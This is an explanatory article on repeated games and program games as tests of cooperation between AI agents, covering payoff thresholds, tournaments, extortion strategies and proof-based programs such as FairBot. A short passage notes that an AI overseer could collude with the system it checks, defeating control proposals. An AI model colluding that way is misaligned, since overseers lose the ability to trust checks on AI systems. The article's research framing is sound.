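# Repeated games and program games as tests of cooperation between AI systems

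## The two kinds of game and why safety researchers use them

Cooperative AI is the study of how people, organisations or AI systems with different goals can reach outcomes that leave all of them better off. Many of its theorems and experiments use one of two simple games. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times, and each sees what the other did before. In a program game, each player submits a computer program, and each program can read the other before it acts. Both come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and both are older than the AI systems researchers now apply them to.

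In a typical case, two small firms each use an AI agent, and the agents agree to test each other's software for faults. Each agent can do a thorough job or hand back a token report. Thorough work is expensive, so each firm does best if its own agent skimps while the other agent is thorough. If both skimp, neither firm learns anything useful, and both are worse off than if both agents had been thorough.

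Such encounters are still fairly rare. In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* described most current multi-agent systems as teams run by a single actor, and mixed populations of agents from different actors as only beginning to appear. In an early trial, *Project Deal*, the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long classified-ads marketplace for employees in its San Francisco office, with AI agents acting for both buyers and sellers.

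### The Prisoner's Dilemma

If we call the thorough job "cooperate" and the token report "defect", and give each outcome a number for how good it is for each firm, we get the Prisoner's Dilemma. It is the standard two-player social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, though all would be better off if all cooperated than if all defected. In each cell below, agent A's payoff comes first.

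| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns A more either way, so A doesn't need to predict what B will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. B is in the same position, so two agents that each reason correctly will both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

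*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses these payoffs to study how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write game-playing programs. For the repeated version, it adds the condition that two cooperators must together earn more than a defector and a cooperator do (here 6 against 5). Otherwise the players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Other researchers use different numbers. The order of the four payoffs makes the game a dilemma, but their sizes also matter once the game repeats, because they determine how strong the temptation to defect is compared with the value of later rounds.

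A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperating alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who defects alone rises from 3 to 5. An equilibrium is stable in this sense but can still be bad for everyone, as when both players defect and get 1 each instead of 3.

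### Repetition, readable programs and selection

In a repeated game, defecting now can reduce a player's later payoffs. After each round, the game continues with probability δ, called the continuation probability. With δ = 0.9, the players can expect ten rounds in all. A player using the strategy called grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. If B plays grim trigger and A defects in the first round, A gains 2 immediately but can earn at most 1 instead of 3 in every later round. With nine later rounds expected, A's expected loss is at least 18. A purely selfish agent therefore does better by cooperating, and two grim-trigger players are in Nash equilibrium.

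Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *CoopEval* that the players must not know when the game will end. If both know that a round is the last, defection dominates in it as before. Both can foresee this, so nothing they do in the previous round can affect it, and defection dominates there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Even when the end is uncertain, cooperation is only one possibility, since a very wide range of payoffs can be stable in a repeated game, according to the folk theorem.

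A program game can produce cooperation in a single round. The players submit programs that read one another's source code and then choose the actions, so many papers call it an open-source game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that no player gains by submitting a different program. For example, if both players submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against all other programs, each earns 3. This is an equilibrium because if one player switches to another program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1. It is also an equilibrium for both players to submit programs that always defect, in which case each earns 1.

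An agent's transparency to another agent is how much the other can learn about its decision procedure before acting. A full exchange of code is an extreme case. Repetition and code exchange are both cooperation mechanisms, which change the rules of a game to make cooperation an equilibrium without changing what the agents want.

Populations of agents can also change without any agent reconsidering its strategy. Emanuel Tewolde, lead author of *CoopEval*, points out in a September 2026 post, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, that people may copy or use an agent more often if it earns more. Researchers model this with replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than the average become more common. If equal numbers of cooperators and defectors are paired at random for one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators earn 1.5 on average and defectors earn 3, so defectors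 spread. They keep spreading because a defector earns more than a cooperator against any mixture of opponents, and the average payoff falls from 2.25 towards 1.

### Why aligned agents still face the dilemma

Well-aligned AI systems can still fail to cooperate with each other. In the narrow sense now common among researchers, an AI system is aligned if it acts on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The numbers in the table already stand for the firms' interests, so an agent that serves its firm faithfully will prefer 5 to 3, and will defect. Alignment in this sense solves only what *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls the "vertical" coordination problem, between a principal and its machine. Cooperative AI mainly concerns "horizontal" problems, where there are several principals and the preferences of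 all of them count.

Two well-meaning agents can face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds with $10,000 each to give away. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to the climate, each fund gets 40,000 units. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000. If one cleans its streets while the other pays for climate work, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000.

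Conitzer and Oesterheld also give a more surprising example, the Traveler's Dilemma, in which the agents almost share a single goal. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7. The overall quality is the lower of the two levels, and humanity cares only about that. Each agent cares about it too, but also gets a bonus of 4 points for choosing the lower level, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9 points. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, because it loses one point of quality and gains two points of bonus. Undercutting the other agent by one level brings the same gain at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2 points.

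The example depends on the numbers chosen. With whole-number quality levels, a bonus of 2 or less would give neither agent a strict reason to undercut a tie, and with no bonus the agents would have the same goal. But Conitzer and Oesterheld note that with more quality levels, the alignment can come arbitrarily close to perfect while the bad equilibrium remains the only one. Near-perfect alignment of each agent therefore does not guarantee a near-perfect result.

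Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that training every agent to be generous would often fail the user. An agent with access to someone's bank account should not give money away without permission, and an agent negotiating a contract should not split the difference if a better deal is available. Tewolde adds that on an open platform nobody can assume that every agent had the same moral training, or that agents told to sacrifice payoff will keep doing so under strong pressure to earn more. These are good reasons not to rely on generosity alone, though it can still be useful. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) still suggests changing how agents are trained to reduce traits such as vengefulness. Cooperation mechanisms are attractive because they can work even without such training.

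### When cooperation is the problem

The same payoffs can describe two agents that set prices for competing shops. Cooperating means keeping the price high, and defecting means undercutting the other shop. Both shops still prefer 3 each to 1 each, but the extra profit comes from customers, who do not appear in the table. This is collusion, meaning cooperation between agents that harms others or defeats the purpose of the system they work in.

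Several proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on one system to check another or argue against it, and Hammond and colleagues warn that collusion between the two would undermine these proposals. A mechanism that helps two firms' agents keep their bargains might also help an AI overseer collude with the system it oversees.

One cannot tell the software-testing firms from the price-fixing shops by looking only at the two players' payoffs. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises work by Idowu and colleagues, who call the task of telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation the boundary problem. A high rate of cooperation in a test game is therefore weak evidence of safety until one also knows who is harmed.

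Dafoe and colleagues recognised this danger in 2020, but hypothesised that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. They argued that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while gains in the ability to threaten or deceive tend to cancel out when everyone has them. The argument seems weakest where the gains are unevenly shared; for example, two sellers whose agents learn to coordinate may face thousands of buyers who cannot. The Cooperative AI Foundation tries to limit the danger by favouring research that advances cooperation more than it advances deception, manipulation or coercion.

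### The research programme

Experiments of this kind go back to the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but cooperative AI became an organised programme with the 2020 agenda by Dafoe and colleagues. They wrote it for a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and argued that their field had concentrated too heavily on games of pure conflict such as chess, Go and two-player poker. In such games one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. To support this argument, they analysed citations and found that about 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to research on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. Yet of the 144 distinct games with two players, two options each and ranked outcomes, the vast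 majority contain some common interest.

The agenda called for work on four things that help agents cooperate: understanding one another, communication, commitment and institutions. Program games are largely a way to study commitment, because a player who submits readable code is bound to a policy that the other side can check. Dafoe and five co-authors made the case to a wider audience in *Nature* in May 2021. *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), from the University of Waterloo, summarises their view that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. The commentary also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that began with a $15 million pledge from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit since renamed Macroscopic Ventures.

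In 2023, Conitzer and Oesterheld set out a more theoretical agenda. They started from repeated games and moved on to situations that are much more plausible for software than for people. An AI agent may meet a copy of itself, read its opponent's code, or have to consider whether it is running inside its opponent's simulation.

The 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues shifted attention from the skills agents need to how groups of agents fail. It divides these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, with collusion as a separate category for undesirable cooperation. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. In one of the report's experiments, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India.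 The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

The report uses "conflict" for any case in which agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could be improved for one of them without making another worse off. Examples include wars and mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a milder example, everyone's AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, and diners would then struggle to find a table. Collusion is the reverse case, in which agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

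Hammond and colleagues expect more capable agents to get better at avoiding miscoordination, but they think conflict and collusion may get worse because these arise from the agents' incentives. This is a good reason to give social dilemmas special attention. Miscoordination is still possible in repeated games and program games because they have many equilibria, and two agents that each aim for a different one may reach neither.

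The programme has since attracted larger funders. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a call for proposals with the Cooperative AI Foundation and others, worth up to $10 million. Its first listed priority is realistic, reproducible test environments, and it notes that most safety evaluations still examine models in isolation.

### What a test game can show

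The Prisoner's Dilemma is useful because it is simple, though it is hardly realistic. The experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows whether an agent gained by defecting. The equilibria are known from theory, so a researcher can distinguish agents that missed a cooperative equilibrium from agents in a game that had none. Researchers can also run many rounds. In the experiments that Tewolde describes, six language models made more than 50,000 decisions. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner emphasise that program games let people inspect and test the submitted code, and sometimes prove facts about it, whereas the reasons for a neural network's choices are usually opaque.

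A theorem can establish that cooperation is stable for players who meet its assumptions, but actual agents may still not learn to cooperate. Training experiments test directly whether they do, for a particular algorithm and set-up. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms have tended to settle on mutual defection in both repeated games and program games, even though both have cooperative equilibria. Tournaments compare strategies, but the ranking depends on who entered, and a strategy that wins among forgiving opponents may do badly among ruthless ones.

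Experiments with language models test agents closer to those that firms now deploy. But as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note, well-known strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma are heavily represented in the models' training data, so a model may play well from memory and do worse in a dilemma it does not recognise. Evidence from real markets avoids the artificiality of experiments, but researchers usually see the prices without the code or the full payoffs, and they have to work out whether the algorithms or something else in the market caused a pattern in those prices.

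## Theorems and tournaments for repeated games

Defecting against a grim-trigger player is clearly a mistake at δ = 0.9, but less clearly so at lower values, because the rounds in which the punishment would fall are less likely to happen. The second round takes place with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on. A payoff of 1 in every round therefore has an expected total of 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

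### When cooperation is an equilibrium

Suppose that B plays grim trigger. If A cooperates throughout, A expects 3/(1 − δ). If A defects in the first round, A gets 5 at once and at most 1 in each later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. Waiting before defecting doesn't help A, because A faces the same comparison in every round until someone defects.

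No strategy can support unbroken mutual cooperation at a lower δ, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 per round, and grim trigger already holds a defector to that minimum. If δ is at least 1/4, however, players can sustain a less cooperative arrangement in which they take turns exploiting each other, and both switch to permanent defection as soon as either breaks the pattern.

Tit for tat is a milder strategy. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the opponent did in the previous round, so an opponent can defect, accept one round of punishment and be back in favour. An opponent who does this over and over gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation is at least as good when

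3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5/(1 − δ²).

This simplifies to 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 2/3. At δ = 0.6, for example, steady cooperation is worth 7.5 and permanent defection only 6.5, but alternating is worth about 7.8. Only these three plans need to be compared, because tit for tat reacts only to the last move. Its opponent is always in one of two situations (tit for tat is about to cooperate, or about to defect), and some best plan makes the same choice each time a situation recurs.

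Both thresholds are low, since a δ of 1/2 means an expected total of two rounds and a δ of 2/3 means three. Similar thresholds appear in single-round games when programs simulate each other, because a simulation can work as a hidden extra round.

Tit for tat has a subtler flaw, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry points out. Suppose two players use it and one of them defects once. If the other retaliates, they take turns exploiting each other, and the retaliator can expect 5/(1 − δ²). Letting the defection pass would yield 3/(1 − δ), which is more whenever δ is above 2/3, as before. The player would then rather not carry out the punishment that supports cooperation. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the strategies remain best replies to each other after every possible history. A pair of tit-for-tat strategies generally isn't subgame perfect. A pair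 of grim-trigger strategies is when δ is at least 1/2, since after a defection both players defect forever and neither gains by cooperating alone.

### The folk theorem

Many other pairs of strategies are stable too. The folk theorem shows how wide a range of average payoffs they can produce. A player's reservation value is the lowest average payoff the other players can hold it to, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A pair of average payoffs is feasible if some mixture of the four cells in the table produces it. According to the folk theorem, as stated in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986), every feasible pair that gives each player more than its reservation value is the result of some Nash equilibrium, provided δ is close enough to 1.

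In the proof, the players follow a sequence of moves that gives the right average payoffs, and if one deviates, the other holds that player to the reservation value forever. With δ near 1, the long punishment outweighs any momentary gain. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that the result also holds in every two-player game when the equilibrium must be subgame perfect. With more players, the result requires an extra condition, which makes it possible to reward those who carry out a punishment.

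In some of these equilibria, one player exploits the other. For example, A and B might both cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds A defects and B cooperates. If either departs from this pattern, both defect permanently. A averages about 4 per round and B about 1.5. At δ = 0.9, B has no better reply, because refusing to be exploited would leave B with 1 per round from then on.

Permanent defection by both players is also an equilibrium, at every value of δ. When δ is high enough, there are also equilibria in which both players cooperate a tenth of the time, or half the time. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach, or whether they will reach one. A high δ makes cooperation possible, but whether the players cooperate depends on what each expects of the other.

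### A known last round

The theorem also requires a game with no foreseeable last round, because a known ending undoes cooperation from the last round back to the first, by an argument called backward induction. Hiding the exact length is not enough if the players share knowledge of an upper limit. If both know that they cannot trade more than a thousand times, they know that they would not cooperate in the thousandth trade, and the same argument works backward from there.

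Backward induction is also fragile because it assumes that each player is certain the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. In a game of exactly ten rounds, suppose A thinks B plays grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. If A always defects, A gets 14 against grim trigger and 10 against the defector. If A instead cooperates until B defects, and defects in round ten whatever happens, A gets 32 against grim trigger and 9 against the defector. The second plan is better whenever q is above 1/19, or about 5%.

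Fudenberg and Maskin proved more generally that, in a long game of fixed length, a small chance that a player is "irrational" in the right way can support roughly any payoffs that the folk theorem allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people do cooperate in long games of known length until the last few rounds. A known ending is therefore a serious threat to cooperation mainly when agents reason far ahead and expect others to do the same.

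### Axelrod's tournaments

Since theory allows so many equilibria, Axelrod looked for good strategies by experiment. In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) reported a tournament between computer programs. Experts in game theory submitted most of the 14 entries. Each entry played a match of fixed length against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won with the highest average score.

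*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) described a second tournament later that year. It was a harder test because the entrants knew the results of the first and could design programs to beat tit for tat. There were 63 strategies, some from computer hobbyists. Rapoport submitted tit for tat again, and it won again. Axelrod used the same payoffs as the running example and announced a 0.00346 chance of stopping after each move, so δ was above 0.99, far above any threshold that matters here. In practice, he drew five match lengths in advance, averaging 151 moves, and used them for every pair.

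Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to five properties. It is nice, meaning that it never defects first. It retaliates at once, forgives as soon as the opponent cooperates again, and is simple enough for opponents to work out. It also isn't envious. Tit for tat cannot outscore its opponent in any single match, because it defects only after the opponent has done so. It won both tournaments by earning high scores through mutual cooperation, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores.

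Tit for tat's victory in Axelrod's second tournament depended partly on chance. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit for tat won 63% of the time, and a more elaborate relative by Otto Borufsen, which came third in 1980, won 31%. Borufsen's program mostly plays tit for tat, but it can break out of long runs of retaliation, and it checks every 25 moves whether the opponent looks random or hostile.

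The mix of entrants mattered even more. The average cooperation rate in the reruns was 75%, probably because many entrants had designed their programs to cooperate with tit for tat. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, the best of the original programs, Borufsen's, came 16th, and strategies produced by machine learning took most of the top places. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, had trained strategies of this kind against more than 170 opponents. The new winners still cooperated with one another, but they exploited weak opponents, which tit for tat never does. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well in every setting they tried.

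One later winner relied on collusion, which was a form of cooperation, in a sense, at the expense of the other entrants. In a 2004 tournament, a group from Southampton entered more than half of the 223 accepted strategies. Its programs recognised each other by an opening sequence of moves. Most of them then let a single master program exploit them, and defected against programs from outside the group to lower the scores of the master's rivals.

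### Mistakes and forgiveness

In Axelrod's tournaments, the move a program chose was always the move it played. If moves sometimes go wrong, tit for tat does badly against itself. One accidental defection sets off a series of alternating retaliations, and a second accident can turn this into mutual defection. For any error rate above zero and below one half, the four possible outcomes become equally common over a long enough game. Each player then averages (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25 points per round, the same as if both chose at random, instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. The rarer the errors, the longer the game must be for the average to fall this far.

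Generous tit for tat deals with this by sometimes forgiving a defection. The payoffs determine how often it can forgive without giving the opponent a reason to defect. An opponent who defects once gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round if punished. If the strategy forgives with probability g and the game is very long, the opponent gains nothing on average by defecting as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be as high as 1/3. When δ is 0.9, the game might end before the punishment round, and the limit falls to about 26%.

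Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a 1 or 0. Suppose two such players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The accidental defector gets 5 and defects again, while the victim gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so they return to cooperation two rounds after the mistake.

The biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund compared these strategies in simulated evolution, where strategies made errors and new mutants kept appearing. When strategies could respond only to the opponent's last move, most runs ended in permanent defection. But if something close to tit for tat was present at the start, it eventually drove back the defectors and then gave way to generous tit for tat. When strategies could also respond to their own last move, 90% of runs reached steady cooperation, and strategies close to win-stay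 lose-shift dominated in more than 90% of those.

Despite that result, win-stay lose-shift is vulnerable to defection under the running payoffs. An opponent who always defects gets 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3, the same as from mutual cooperation. Because the 5 comes first, defection gives the higher expected payoff if there is any chance that the game will end. So although two players using win-stay lose-shift recover well from errors, they are not in equilibrium here at any δ below 1.

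Knight and colleagues also reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1% chance that each move would flip. The average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, and tit for tat dropped below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. They concede that the comparison is a little unfair, since entrants who expected errors would have written more forgiving programs.

### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a simple strategy can force an unequal split on an opponent who is free to respond. For three decades, most people who studied the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma had assumed this was impossible. Their zero-determinant strategies, named after a step in the proof, choose the next move with fixed probabilities that depend only on what happened in the last round. A player using one can enforce a fixed linear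 relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does.

In one of their examples, X wants its gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 to be three times Y's gain. The third column below shows how far each outcome departs from that target, and the last column gives X's strategy.

| Last round | Gains over 1 (X, Y) | X's gain minus 3 × Y's gain | Chance that X cooperates next |
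|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only X cooperates | −1, 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperates | 4, −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defect | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

To set its probability of cooperating, X starts with 1 if it cooperated in the last round or 0 if it defected, then adds 1/26 of the number in the third column. After mutual cooperation, this gives 1 − 4/26, or 11/13. Over a long game, X's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so these adjustments must average zero. The third column must therefore average zero too, which means that X's gain is three times Y's. This holds whatever strategy Y uses, and Press and Dyson show that a longer memory wouldn't help Y either.

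If Y always defects, both players average 1. If Y does better than that, X's gain above 1 is three times Y's. Y does best by cooperating every time, which gives X an average of about 3.73 and Y about 1.91. If Y adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score, it will tend to move towards cooperating every time. Tit for tat is the fair member of the same family of strategies, with a ratio of 1 instead of 3.

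Press and Dyson distinguish this kind of adaptive player from one that recognises X as an agent who might change its strategy. The second kind of player can refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' scores, in the hope that X will offer better terms. But if X has fixed its strategy and stopped paying attention, refusal achieves nothing. X would get 5 per round by defecting against a Y that always cooperates, so the two strategies aren't in equilibrium, and X's extortion works on a reasoning opponent only if X seems committed to its strategy.

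Evidence from people is mixed. In the first laboratory test, extortionate programs outscored their human opponents but earned less than generous programs, because people cooperated with them only half as often. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) disputes this and suggests that subjects in the earlier test may have had too little chance to learn.

The evolutionary reply is stronger, because extortion can't spread in a population of reciprocators. When two extortioners meet, each enforces a gain three times the other's, which is possible only if both gain nothing, so they get 1 each. An extortioner also ends up with 1 against tit for tat, while two tit-for-tat players get 3 each. If extortion did take over, even an unconditional cooperator would do better than the extortioners around it (1.91 against 1). *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's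 Dilemma Games* (2012) examines how such strategies fare in evolving populations. They may be most useful in helping a population escape universal defection. An extortioner among defectors earns the same 1 as everyone else, so extortion can become common by chance, and cooperators can then begin to spread.

Some zero-determinant strategies are generous. They always cooperate after a round of mutual cooperation, and they accept the larger share of any shortfall below the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3. When Knight and colleagues combined Axelrod's entries with those from a later tournament built around zero-determinant strategies, a generous one came first. The argument that extortion dies out assumes that agents who earn less become less common. Extortion could persist where a single dominant seller deals with many small, adaptive buyers, because the seller doesn't have to compete with copies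 of itself.

### What this predicts for AI agents

If AI agents respond to incentives as the theory assumes, cooperation should rise with δ, and fairly abruptly around the thresholds. δ depends on the chance of meeting the same partner again, so a firm that hires a new agent for every job has a δ near 0 with each of them, however many jobs it offers. Actual systems may be less sensitive to δ. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) found that two of the five models did not respond to the stopping probability.

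Noise should reduce cooperation, by an amount that depends on how the agents handle errors. For the agents testing each other's software, an error might be a thorough report that gets lost, or one that the other agent mistakes for a token effort. If both agents retaliate strictly, a single error could lead to a long series of retaliations. More forgiving agents would recover, but developers would have to limit their forgiveness, or other agents would learn to exploit it.

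The mix of partners also matters, and its effect depends on δ. Suppose some agents in a population play tit for tat, the rest always defect, and randomly drawn pairs play a repeated game. At δ = 0.9, tit for tat earns more than defection once about 6% of the population (1 in 17) plays it, and under replicator dynamics it then takes over. At δ = 2/3, the required share is a third. Below those shares, defection takes over. Two markets with the same rules and the same types of agent could therefore end up in opposite states because they started with different shares of each type. An experimenter who pairs an agent only with copies of itself is testing it at a share of 100%, the most favourable case for a reciprocator.

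## Theorems on programs that compare code or prove things about it

The simplest program that can secure cooperation in a single round, described earlier, cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, credits it to Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Ariel Rubinstein presented it again in 1998, as did Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, in the paper that introduced program equilibrium. Researchers now often call it CliqueBot.

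### Programs that recognise copies

CliqueBot compares the opponent's text with its own, so it needs access to its own source code. A programmer can arrange this by writing a quine, a program that reproduces its own text. The comparison always finishes, so two CliqueBots never get stuck analysing each other. They are in equilibrium because CliqueBot defects against a player who submits any other text.

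The same device can enforce many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates. Under the theorem, players can achieve a set of payoffs in a program equilibrium if and only if the payoffs are feasible and give each player at least its reservation value. "Feasible" is narrower here than in a repeated game, because the players must produce the payoffs by randomising independently, without a shared coin or an agreement to take turns. But the theorem needs no condition like a high δ, because a program can detect a deviation in the opponent's text and punish it in the same round.

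As in repeated games, some of these equilibria favor one player. Suppose the agreed text has B's program cooperate and A's program toss a coin between cooperating and defecting. A then averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B can't do better by submitting something else, because A's program defects against any other text, which leaves B with at most 1. Making code readable doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach any more than repeating the game does.

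CliqueBot's cooperation is also fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy breaks it. The comment doesn't change how the program runs, but the texts no longer match, so both programs defect and the payoffs fall from 3 each to 1 each. The same happens if one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of approved partners, but the list would cover only programs the programmer already knew about, and every update to a partner would require a new entry.

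*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves a similar result for commitments in general, such as legal contracts or promises to match a competitor's price. Two promises of the form "I will if you will" can be circular, and the model avoids this by having each player choose from a fixed set of commitment devices that respond to each other. For any two-player game, a single set of devices can support every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least its reservation value. The commitments are voluntary because each player can still choose to play the original game without one.

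### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A less fragile program would respond to what the opponent does and ignore how the opponent's code is written. It could run that code to find out, but if the opponent does the same, each run starts another and neither program finishes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical proof instead. Its program FairBot searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise.

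The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs are strings of symbols, and a fixed code can assign each string its own number. Peano arithmetic can then express statements about what a program does, or about what can be proved, as statements about numbers.

FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. This holds as long as everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, because it then can't prove that a defecting opponent cooperates. No opponent can therefore get 5 by defecting while FairBot cooperates, so the most any opponent can get is 3.

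It is harder to see what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will. It seems that each would have to prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on forever, so both searches would fail and both programs would defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell put a version of this question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and roughly 95% predicted defection after about five minutes of discussion in small groups (*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, 2022).

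In fact, the two programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □P stand for the statement "P has a proof", and let ⊢ mean that the system proves what follows. Löb's theorem is then:

If ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

In words, if a system can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that statement for every P. If it could prove it for the false statement 0 = 1, for example, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove 0 = 1. This is surprising, because the statement sounds like something a sensible system should accept for every P.

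For two FairBots, the implication follows from their code. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates.

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 does, so □A → B. Likewise, □B → A. Peano arithmetic can prove both facts from the source code.
2. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. By steps 1 and 2, a proof of "A and B" would make both programs cooperate, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
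4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem shows how step 4 removes the infinite regress. Logicians can construct a sentence, Ψ, that refers to itself and means "If this sentence has a proof, both FairBots cooperate." Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Together, these give a proof that both FairBots cooperate. The FairBots find it and cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both FairBots cooperate, which is what Ψ means. This argument therefore proves Ψ, so both FairBots cooperate. The argument has a fixed, finite length because one self-referring sentence replaces the endless chain.

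Mutual defection would also have fit what the two programs were designed to do. It does not occur because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects only if it finds none. Two CupodBots, discussed below, both defect because each acts on a proof that the other will defect.

FairBot 2 cannot exploit FairBot 1 by waiting to defect until FairBot 1 has found a proof that FairBot 2 cooperates. A program that did this would have different code, and FairBot 1 would have read that code and found no such proof. This holds even though, as Critch explains, nothing FairBot 2 prints after the proof is found can influence FairBot 1.

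Because FairBot doesn't depend on matching text, two FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate. Barasz and colleagues showed that two FairBots can also cooperate when they use different axioms, including some pairs of axiom systems that contradict each other, provided both systems can prove the facts that the argument needs.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates whatever code it reads. FairBot earns 3 from this, when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect in this case. PrudentBot cooperates only if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent cooperates with it, and a proof in a slightly stronger system that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with DefectBot, so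 PrudentBot defects against it and earns 5.

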